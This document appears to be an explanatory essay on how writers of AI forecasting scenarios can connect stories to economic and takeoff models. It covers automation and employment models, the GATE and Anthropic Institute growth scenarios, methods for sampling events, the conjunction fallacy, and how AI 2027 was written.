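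Bessen's explanation is that a high price leaves many possible uses unmet. The first price cuts make many of them affordable, and later cuts make little difference because few are left. A writer can therefore base the elasticity on how much unmet demand an industry has. An article in Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that clients already buy about as many legal memos, financial models and consulting decks as they want. The article also notes that accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, so a growing industry can still lay off workers in one occupation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that, for an occupation to grow, technology must also be a poor substitute for its workers.

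The formula works best for modest amounts of automation. With *e* fixed at 1.5, it implies that automating 90% of an industry's work would triple its employment. In practice, demand would stop growing well before that, and once AI could do all the work, extra sales would create no jobs. Even for a modest change, the number of layoffs is an estimated detail, because takeoff models contain neither the elasticity nor labour's share of costs. The company that lays people off and the month it does so are invented details.

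Real declines are also hard to attribute to AI. According to Brookings, researchers found that job postings had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

An industry that sheds workers doesn't necessarily raise unemployment, because other industries may hire them. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may force workers into new industries and occupations. The effect on the whole economy depends on how easily workers can move, and models differ sharply on this.

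### GATE: fast growth without a labour market

GATE ranks all labour tasks, including manual ones, from easiest to hardest to automate, and counts the share that AI can do. Over most of the range, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points to that share. The list of tasks is fixed, so no new tasks appear for people to do.

With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Epoch AI considers the default results too aggressive to be plausible, and called the 23% growth that they give for 2027 extremely unlikely. It therefore built three optional add-ons to slow the model down:

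- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers can't move from automated tasks to others.

With all three switched on, gross world product grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Epoch AI compares this to East Asian economies' fastest growth in the twentieth century.

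Growth is high because AI labour can multiply much faster than the human workforce. The limit comes from the tasks that only people can do, since GATE treats tasks as complements: a shortage of one kind of work holds back the value of the rest. The equations in *GATE* give the size of this limit. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI can do, and suppose that AI labour on those tasks becomes practically unlimited. The economy's combined labour input can then rise at most by these factors:

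if workers move freely: (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

if workers can't move: (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

Here *ρ* measures how well one task can substitute for another, and GATE's default is −0.65. At 40% automation, the maximum is about 3.7 times the original labour input if all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and about 2.2 times if none do. Even the lower maximum leaves room for several years of very fast growth.

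A writer can't work out how many people lose their jobs from the 12% figure, even though it is calculated on the assumption that no worker can change tasks. The paper describes displaced workers as leaving the labour force for good, but its production equation keeps them at their old task and adds their work to the AI's. GATE has no wages, prices or unemployment rate, so a writer who wants to include layoffs alongside its growth figures needs another source for them.

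GATE's default run puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. With the first two add-ons, the share is still about 15%. Epoch AI isn't certain why actual investment is so much lower. A story that borrows GATE's growth but shows a much smaller build-out of chips and data centres departs from the model, because those chips run the AI workers.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios: growth with unemployment

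Korinek and colleagues model the United States from 2026 to 2030 and divide its workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4% of workers and are the only ones AI affects directly in the model. The other group includes everyone else, from electricians to cooks. The researchers chose three sets of inputs and did not assign probabilities to them.

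| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All labour that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
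| Labour's share of income (60% in 2024) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does "almost half" of cognitive work, since all of the 30% falls on cognitive occupations and 30 divided by 62.4 is 48%. In the substantial scenario, AI *could* do about half of cognitive work, but people use it for less than half of that. A writer who confused "can do half" with "does half" would use the extreme scenario's unemployment rate of 17.9% instead of the substantial scenario's 4.5%.

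#### How automation becomes unemployment

Out of 1,000 workers, 624 start in cognitive occupations and 376 in other occupations. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, output rises, and so does demand for the work AI can't do. In the extreme scenario, the model's formula implies the other occupations grow by 39%, to about 522 workers. The labour force is fixed, so those 146 extra workers have to come from cognitive occupations, which shrink by 23%.

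Cognitive workers can't all move to the other group at once. In the model, a cognitive worker looking for a job in the other group searches only 4% as effectively as someone already in it. The figure is 17% in normal times, but Korinek and colleagues lowered it because managers and professionals rarely switch and many people would be looking at the same time. There is no data yet to determine the right value, because AI hasn't displaced a significant share of workers.

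Employers also adjust slowly, in this case by lowering pay. The model closes half the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the wage that would employ everyone in each year. This choice largely determines whether the extreme scenario is about lost jobs or lost pay:

| How cognitive wages adjust | Wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% |
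| Half the gap each year (the standard setting) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

AI does the same work in all three rows. GDP differs fairly little, ending between 29% and 37% above its path without AI. A story could therefore keep the model's automation and most of its growth with either mass unemployment among office workers or almost none.

Employment can fall without layoffs. When a firm in the model has too many staff, it first stops replacing people who quit, and it lays off workers only if that isn't enough. In normal times about 0.63% of cognitive workers quit each month, or roughly 7% a year. In the substantial scenario, the number of cognitive jobs falls by 3.9% over three and a half years, so firms could make the whole reduction through a hiring freeze. Dramatic layoff announcements would fit the extreme scenario much better.

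The paper's curves for capability and adoption both rise slowly and then speed up. In the extreme scenario, the share of labour that AI performs or assists rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 7% at the start of 2028, 17% at the start of 2029 and 30% at the start of 2030. More than 40% of the increase comes in 2029. A story that spread job losses evenly from 2026 to 2030 would show too many early on and too few at the end.

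#### Where the growth goes

In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Productivity gains raise output by about 13%, and most of the remaining growth comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Labour's share of GDP falls to 45.2%, so workers as a group earn about 60% of what GDP would have been without AI (0.452 × 1.32). That is almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Cognitive workers lose both jobs and pay, while pay in other occupations rises by 34%.

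That fall in labour's share depends heavily on the assumption that AI creates no new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues cite research that new tasks appeared about as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast over the next three decades. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests this assumption in a separate model, in which labour's share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation.

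The supply of capital also affects average pay. In the extreme scenario, pay ends 9% below its path without AI if investors respond weakly to higher returns, and 30% above that path if they supply any amount of capital at the old rate of return.

Faster research contributes very little. It makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Any self-improvement by AI enters the model only through the assumed productivity gains. A writer can't use this model to get from a research speedup to 15% growth, because it has no step that connects them.

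#### What the model leaves out

The model has no recessions. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to more job losses, but the scenarios leave this effect out. They also exclude financial turmoil, political reactions, catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics. If a story adds a stock market crash and an emergency benefits law after unemployment among office workers reaches 18%, both events come from outside the model. The crash would raise unemployment and the law would also change it, so the model's later figures would no longer hold.

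Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft raised a more basic doubt, about whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. In the model, the answer largely follows from an assumption. Where AI helps a worker with a task instead of replacing the worker, the labour needed follows the same formula as in the industry example above, with *e* set to 0.5. Cheaper cognitive work therefore never attracts enough extra demand to keep everyone employed. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of *e* range from below 1 to above 1. If it were above 1, AI assistance would lead employers to hire more workers.

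### Why the two growth rates don't belong on one curve

The percentages in the two results measure different things, so 12% growth at 40% automation and 15% growth at almost half can't be read as two points on one line.

| | GATE with all add-ons | Anthropic Institute, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | World | United States |
| Tasks AI could affect | All labour tasks, including manual ones | Cognitive tasks only |
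| Share AI can do | 40% of all labour tasks | 50% of all labour tasks |
| Share AI does or assists | No separate figure | 30% of all labour tasks, 48% of cognitive ones |
| Delay in adoption | None | Yes |
| Displaced workers | Can't change tasks | Search for new jobs, with difficulty |
| Growth | 12% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | Not calculated | 11.9% overall |

Adoption makes a large difference to GDP growth. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers were that AI would be able to do 44% of labour tasks by 2030 but would be used for only 40% of those. When they ran each person's answers through the model, median GDP growth was 5.3%. That is less than half of GATE's 12%, even though the survey's level of capability was slightly higher. Adoption probably isn't the only cause of the gap, because GATE also assumes far more investment.

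A writer who wants both growth and job losses in a story should take them from the same run of the same model. Combining the Anthropic Institute's unemployment rate with GATE's growth would mix contradictory assumptions about whether displaced workers can change jobs.

### From capability to revenue

An AI company's revenue is easier to connect to capability than layoffs are, because it leaves out most of the labour market. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

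later revenue = present revenue × 10^(gain in ECI / 15)

With the index rising by 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold every year if the trend continued. Anthropic's revenue had grown at about that rate for several years, but the AI Futures Project expects slower growth, and its median estimates for the current rate are between five and seven times a year. After two years, a company that starts with $10 billion in revenue would reach $1 trillion on the simple trend, or $250–490 billion at the slower rates.

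One reason for caution is that revenue depends not only on capability but also on the share of its chips that a company uses to serve customers and the profit margin it earns from them. If a company moved chips from research to customers, for example, its revenue would grow even if its AI didn't improve, but that growth would eventually run out. The group also doubts that the relationship between capability and revenue would be exponential even if those other factors stayed constant.

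Revenue can't keep rising tenfold every year for long. After four years, the same company would take in $100 trillion a year, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of what all the world's workers earn.

The AI Futures Project uses this relationship to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, by guessing how much the leading company would be earning at that point. A writer who wants revenue figures for a story uses it in the other direction, from capability to revenue. If the writer also takes the Automated Coder's arrival date from the revenue method, the company's revenue on that date is the original guess, so it isn't evidence that the date is plausible.

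AI revenue is also weak evidence about employment. A law firm that spends $1 million a year on AI may have replaced ten people, or it may have bought the AI for lawyers it still employs.

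## Methods for choosing specific events, and what detail does to probability

A takeoff model can estimate how much AI speeds up research in March 2027, but it doesn't specify in which month a cyberattack happens or why a law passes. A writer who fills these gaps with the most likely event at each point will end up with too few extraordinary events, as Lifland explained on AXRP. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any month is that it doesn't happen.

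### The likeliest step and the typical path

Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%. The chances of each number of events are:

| Extraordinary events in 36 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three or more | 9% |

Over the 36 months, the most likely number of events is one. But a story that puts its single event in month 14 has a probability of only about 1%, while a story with no events has a probability of 33%. Every specific story with an event is less likely than the story with none, although together the stories with events make up two-thirds of the total probability. A writer therefore has to choose between the single most probable story and one with a typical number of events.

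The date of the event raises a similar problem. The first event is most likely to happen in month 1, because by any later month it may already have happened. The median is month 23, so a writer who wants a typical story should put the event near then.

The answer also depends on how broadly the writer defines an event, as Lifland acknowledged. Suppose the 3% consists of six kinds of shock, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a stock market crash, each with a 0.5% chance per month. Over three years, each kind has only about a 17% chance. A writer who considers them one at a time will leave out all six, even though at least one will probably happen. A better method is to decide how many shocks the story should have, and then choose which ones.

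### What each added detail costs

Adding details to a story makes the story as a whole less likely to be right. If each detail independently has an 80% chance of being right, a story with five details has about a 33% chance of being right about all of them (0.8^5), and a story with ten has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). The expected share of correct details is 80% in both cases, so the longer story is just as accurate by that measure.

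Details in a story are rarely independent. If the first of ten details has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given everything before it, all ten come true about half the time. A writer can therefore judge a new event by how likely it is if the story so far has happened. But this dependence also makes errors cluster. If a blockade in chapter two never happens, the chip shortage and the emergency law that follow from it probably won't happen either.

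Some unlikely details are hard to avoid. *AI 2027* had to give its AIs particular goals, and Lifland recalled putting the chance of the chosen goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. On that estimate, the complete story is at most 20% likely, however likely the rest of it is.

### Author judgement with expert review

Most writers choose events by judgement and ask experts to criticise the result. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers with a content cutoff of April 2025, comes with an unusually full account of the process:

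1. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research.
2. It cut these to nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI agents could speed up AI research and development at least threefold.
3. It took all the possible combinations of answers, of which there are 2^9, or 512.
4. It discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, the team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512.
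5. It grouped the rest into ten narratives and drafted them year by year.
6. It consulted 20 outside experts and revised the drafts.

The fourth step involves a lot of judgement about relevance as well as likelihood. The team left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures plausible but less relevant to policymakers. The remaining stories are therefore not a representative sample of possible futures, and the team chose not to give them probabilities.

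The grid also produces few events. In the second step, the team cut a Chinese move against Taiwan as a factor, but one of the finished scenarios still includes an invasion of Taiwan. The nine answers did not determine that invasion, so the writers had to decide on it separately.

The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but after expert review it added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long stand-off. The reviewers included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson, and the team used *AI 2027*'s compute forecast as an upper bound for its own figures, so any agreement between these scenarios and *AI 2027* is weak evidence for either.

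The Centre for Future Generations worked out its numbers after writing its stories. Training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest group of scenarios and 3.5-fold in the fastest. In one group, growth slows sharply because of a major AI incident in 2028. These figures make the stories easier to compare, but they come from the stories, so they can't also be evidence for them.

Expert review may not solve Lifland's problem. A reviewer who checks events one at a time is likely to question a strange event and pass over an uneventful year. Asking reviewers how many shocks of a given size they expect in three years would test the story as a whole.

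### Drawing shocks at random

Looking back at *AI 2027*, Lifland told AXRP that "maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening". A writer could sample shocks by listing several kinds, giving each a monthly probability, and drawing a random number from 1 to 100 for every month of the story. If the probabilities add up to 3%, a draw of 1, 2 or 3 means that a shock happens, and a second draw decides which kind. The writer then changes the model's inputs and reruns it before continuing the story, because a shock such as a blockade of Taiwan would reduce the supply of chips and delay every later milestone.

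Lifland cautioned that this gives critics something to attack with each strange event, since that exact event was very unlikely. Writers may also be tempted to draw again, since a third of first draws would contain no shock. A writer who keeps drawing until the plot becomes interesting is back to choosing by judgement. Publishing several draws would avoid this. Random draws also don't make the underlying probabilities more accurate. If the true monthly chance were 1% instead of 3%, the chance of a shock within three years would be 30%, not 67%.

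A writer can similarly pick one complete run of the takeoff model instead of the median of each output, since the medians may never occur together in any run. Within a single run, a late coding milestone comes with the slow growth in compute that helped cause it, so events based on the two will be consistent.

Climate researchers use a related method called scenario discovery. They run a model many times with different inputs, group the runs with similar outcomes, and write narratives about those groups. *The Emergence of Climate Change Mitigation Action by Society* (Greeven, Kraan and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision-makers, to study how society might respond to climate change. Like an AI story based on a takeoff model, it turns numbers into narrative. But its model simulates people taking action, which most takeoff models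 don't. Grouping the runs of those takeoff models could separate fast takeoffs from slow ones, but it couldn't produce events such as a protest or a treaty.

### Role-play exercises

Role-play can supply the missing decisions. *Methods for translating narrative scenarios into quantitative assessments of land use change* (Mallampalli, Mavrommati and colleagues, 2016) describes how land-use researchers do this. The researchers and local people design a game that represents the present situation, then change its rules or constraints to match each scenario. The players decide what to do, and the researchers use those decisions as inputs to a simulation or turn them directly into maps of future land use.

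An AI version could work in turns. A game master announces the compute and research speedup that the model gives for the next few months, and players acting as companies and governments decide how to respond. If one government steals a rival's AI, the game master uses the model to work out how much this speeds up that government's research, then announces new figures for the next turn.

The main advantage of games is that players react to one another. A writer working alone knows what every character is planning, which makes it hard to write a believable misunderstanding. Mallampalli and colleagues say the games capture a wide range of behaviour, including how people adapt. They also warn that games take a lot of time and depend on committed players, who may act to make the game interesting instead of doing what they really would. Such play would produce too many surprises, the opposite of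 Lifland's problem.

Mallampalli and colleagues add that researchers may have to play a game several times to get consistent results. Even ten games give only a rough idea of how likely an event is. If the government takes over the leading company in six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 26% to 88%. That interval assumes the games are independent, which they aren't if the same people play each time. The rate also measures what players do, which may differ from what real governments would do.

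### Translation rules from environmental research

Environmental researchers have spent decades connecting stories to models, but they usually start with the story, while AI writers start with the model. In the story-and-simulation approach, experts and members of the public write a narrative about, for example, Europe's water supply in 2050. Researchers translate it into numbers, run a model with them, and use the results to revise the narrative, and they may repeat this several times. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, the approach seems to assume that a model already exists, as one does for AI stories built on a takeoff model.

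*The potential of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for semi-quantitative scenario development* (Kok, 2009) describes the weak link between stories and numbers as the main drawback of the approach. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, notes that more comprehensive storylines can have several equally plausible interpretations. The word "region", for instance, could mean a group of countries, one country or part of one.

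#### From words to numbers

Fuzzy sets, a mathematical way of handling vague words, can make the translation repeatable. Researchers on the European climate project IMPRESSIONS asked participants what percentage range they had in mind for phrases such as "high increase". For each phrase, they combined the answers into a curve that peaks at the median answer and falls to zero at the lowest and highest, then used the curve's centre of gravity as the phrase's value. If the curve is a triangle, this value is the average of the lowest, median and highest answers, so 40%, 80% and 150% would give 90%.

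For changes in food imports since 2010, the project's results were:

| Phrase | Number |
|---|---|
| High increase | +88% |
| Low increase | +22% |
| No change | 0% |
| Low decrease | −27% |
| High decrease | −63% |

One narrative had a low increase by 2025, a low increase by 2055 and a high decrease by 2100, so the model used +22%, +22% and −63%.

Rules like these make the words and numbers consistent, but the numbers can still change from one round to the next. *Bridging the gap between qualitative and quantitative* (Bärlund, Flörke and colleagues, 2011) describes a project that held three workshops, wrote four storylines about European water, and used participants' questionnaires to help set the inputs of a water model. Kok and colleagues (2015) used this project and a later one to study what happened when participants estimated the model's inputs themselves. The words and numbers matched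 fully, but the numbers "changed strongly" between rounds. Kok and colleagues concluded that aligning stories with models takes at least two rounds, and preferably three or more.

Mallampalli and colleagues compared ten translation methods, including fuzzy sets, role-playing games, surveys and reading the literature. They rated each on features such as how well it suits public workshops and which models it works with. Their ratings are subjective, and they did not test which method produces the most accurate forecasts, so the review is more useful for finding a method that fits a project than for deciding how far to trust the result.

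#### From numbers to words

Writers of AI stories can also define vague terms before starting, for example by deciding what fall in employment counts as "mass layoffs". With the food-import figures above, a model output of +50% is closer to "low increase" than to "high increase", which many writers wouldn't have guessed. Writers also need to work in several rounds, because rerunning the model after a theft or a new law may rule out events they have already planned.

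Reducing a story to a number discards information, so writing a story from a number requires adding information. Many stories fit a 22% rise in food imports, for example. A translation rule can identify which stories are compatible with that number, but it can't determine which one to use.

One of the ten methods does help with the choice. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate a model parameter *z* from a scenario *S*:

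P(z | S) ∝ P(S | z) × P(z)

Here P(*z*) is how likely each value was to begin with, and P(*S* | *z*) is how well the scenario fits that value. An AI writer can get the first from the takeoff model and needs to estimate only the second. Suppose a model gives three possible research speedups, and the writer guesses how likely the government would be to take over the leading company at each one:

| Research speedup | Probability in the model | Chance of a takeover at that speedup | Chance of both |
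|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 10% |

In these figures, which are made up for illustration, the overall chance of a takeover is 18.5%. A takeover would have a 50% chance in a story with a speedup of 10, but would be a rare shock in one with a speedup of 2. If a takeover did happen, the probability that the speedup was 10 would rise from 20% to 54%, so the takeover is an estimated detail.

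### How detail changes judged probability

Adding a detail can never make an event more likely. For example, a recession caused by a blockade is just one way for a recession to happen. Yet people often judge the more detailed event to be more likely, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. They published the best-known experiments on it in 1983.

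In one experiment, 245 Canadian students estimated the chances of various events in the following year. Some judged a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and others judged an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average (geometric mean) estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

Professionals made the same error. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations at 0.47% on average, more than three times as high.

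Causal links seem to matter a lot to the effect. When students were asked about a man from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the corresponding error when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men. Stories consist largely of causes and effects, so they may be especially likely to produce this error.

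Tversky and Kahneman also noted that people tend to overrate the probability of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, compared with outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. This makes Lifland's problem worse, because people tend to overestimate the chance of a smooth path to superintelligence in ten plausible steps and underestimate the chance that one of many possible shocks will interrupt it.

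#### Objections to the experiments

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1996 that many such errors disappear when questions ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in the commentary *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support Gigerenzer. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many out of 100 men, and to 11% when respondents first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

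A writer can use the same trick by imagining 100 futures that match the story so far, then estimating how many include a recession and how many include a blockade that causes one. Comparing the two counts makes it easier to notice if the second is larger than the first, which is impossible.

Another objection, which a reader raised in a comment under *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is that the inconsistency alone doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been too confident, or the detail may have improved their estimate by reminding them of a plausible cause that the other forecasters overlooked. The objection is sound, so a reader can't correct for a vivid story by lowering every probability by a fixed amount.

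#### What happens when experts imagine scenarios

According to a summary on Econlib (2006), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. Each outcome had become easier to imagine and seemed more likely.

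The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so the extra detail made their forecasts worse. The effect was largest among specialists in the country concerned whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs avoided much of the error by dismissing the stranger scenarios. The open-minded experts whom writers of AI stories would most like as reviewers may therefore be the easiest to persuade that a detailed scenario is more likely than it is.

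*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports a more encouraging result from a later experiment. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training, which lasted about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more possibilities and use decision trees, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

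The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. In the first year, people who worked alone had these average scores, depending on when they made their forecasts:

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
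| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, scenario training worked better than no training but less well than probability training, which taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training for the second year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later found that less than an hour of training in how to avoid common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments.

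The two results are compatible, because Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities when they imagined scenarios, and the tournament's forecasters had instructions designed to prevent that. But the training combined several lessons, so the experiment can't show whether imagining scenarios helped or whether the warnings produced the whole benefit. The effects could also be larger or smaller for readers of AI stories, because the conjunction experiments used descriptions of a sentence or two, not scenarios as long as a novella.

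### What specific events are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but considered them a poor main tool for estimating how likely it is. They also noted that a forecast of 6–9% inflation can be more valuable than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

Lifland defends detailed stories on similar grounds. A specific event gives other people something to disagree with, and writing it can expose a problem the author hadn't noticed. The *AI 2027* team tried to write a happy ending in which the world slows AI down for much longer than a few months, but struggled to find political events that would make it believable. They could have recommended a slowdown in general terms without looking for those events. Their difficulty doesn't show that a long slowdown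 is impossible, since other writers might have found believable events.

Specific events can also test a model, but only if their probability differs under rival assumptions. Suppose an AI company's revenue has a 60% chance of growing tenfold in a year if takeoff is fast, and a 15% chance if it is slow. If revenue does grow tenfold, the odds of a fast takeoff quadruple. If it doesn't, they fall by about half. An invented detail, such as the leaked memo in *AI 2027*, can't provide this kind of test.

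## How AI 2027 and AI 2040 were written, and where they depart from their models

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* with five research supplements, which forecast compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The team worked on the story and the supplements side by side for months, though some readers assumed that it had built the models first and written the story from the results. Some supplements shaped the plot much more than others.

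### How the team wrote AI 2027

Work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of the first draft with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of the year. Dean worked part-time on the compute and security forecasts. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

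The AI Futures Project says it wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. It wasn't aiming for any particular ending. It wrote the racing ending first and later added the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct from memory how each supplement had affected the story:

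| Supplement | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | The team made a first version in early 2024 and copied the figures, with later revisions, straight into the story |
| AI goals | Early versions settled which goals the AIs end up with |
| Security | It confirmed that the theft of an AI was likely and informed decisions about events such as cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | It informed the choice of milestones and the research speedup at each one, but neither author was sure how much it changed the pace |
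| Timelines | It was mostly a check on a date the team had already chosen |

The date in AI 2027 came from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) was 2027 when the project started. He based this on a crude early version of one of the timelines models and on arguments about how much AIs would gain from training on long tasks. Before publication, more modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of time and wouldn't change the story's implications. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

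Lifland explained that the compute forecast had so much more influence because a writer can change the number of chips in a finished story without changing much else, whereas making takeoff twice as slow, or moving it to 2029, means rewriting almost every scene.

The website uses METR's graph of time horizons to support the date, but the AI Futures Project did not use the graph to choose it. The project told a reader that it had mostly finished the story before METR published the graph.

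Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the website, compared the timelines model to a rough estimate that a blogger makes halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought the comparison was partly right but undersold the models. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible.

The model therefore served as a check on the story, but only a loose one. When his median moved by a year, the story's date didn't change, so only a larger disagreement would have changed it. The team also developed the published model after choosing the date, so the model's agreement with that date is weaker evidence for it. The story and the timelines forecast are therefore not two separate reasons to believe that a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027.

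The team also drew on about 25 role-play exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours in a scenario that starts in April 2027, after China has stolen a superhuman coder. The team chose April because it considered this the last point in the story "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and it expected governments to consider extreme moves after that. The exercises always include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. *AI 2027* includes cyberattacks but no invasion, so on this point it is calmer than some of the exercises.

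### How the milestones compare with the forecast

If the takeoff forecast mainly supplied milestones and speedups, the story should match it better on speedups than on dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland published the dates side by side:

| Milestone | Forecast median | 80% interval | Date in the racing ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | None | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
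| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The forecast takes its March 2027 date for the superhuman coder from the story, so the match in the first row is not a successful prediction. All the other medians depend on that date. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2029, they would have to move about two years later, even if the forecast was right about everything that followed.

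The last two story dates in the table apply only to the racing ending, because the two endings split after the whistleblower's leak in October 2027.

Superintelligence arrives four months before the forecast median, but the story doesn't rush every step:

| Step | Median length in the forecast | Length in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.6 months | 5 months |
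| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 1.9 months | 1 month |
| Whole takeoff | 13 months | 9 months |

The three medians add up to almost exactly the length of the story's takeoff. The forecast's 13 months also allow for long delays. The story has none, so its takeoff is unusually smooth.

Compute can't explain the early date. The forecast assumes that training compute stops growing, but in the story it keeps growing at its normal rate, which should make the story somewhat faster. The effect is largest at the start. Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year without AI. If AI makes algorithmic progress 5 times faster, algorithms contribute five units and compute still contributes one, so growing compute adds 20%. At a speedup of 250, it adds 0.4%. But the first step is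 the one that takes longer in the story than in the forecast, and the last step, where compute hardly matters, takes about half as long as in the forecast.

The speedups match more closely. The forecast assigns one to each milestone, and its rule for filling in the values between them gives a figure for any month. Applying that rule to the story's own dates gives the last column here:

| Month in 2027 | Speedup in the story | Speedup from the forecast's rule |
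|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 5 |
| June | 10 | About 10 |
| August | 25 | 25 |
| September | About 50 | About 36 |

This fits the authors' recollection that takeoff modelling informed the speedups. It doesn't make the speedups more accurate, since both columns are based on the same people's estimates.

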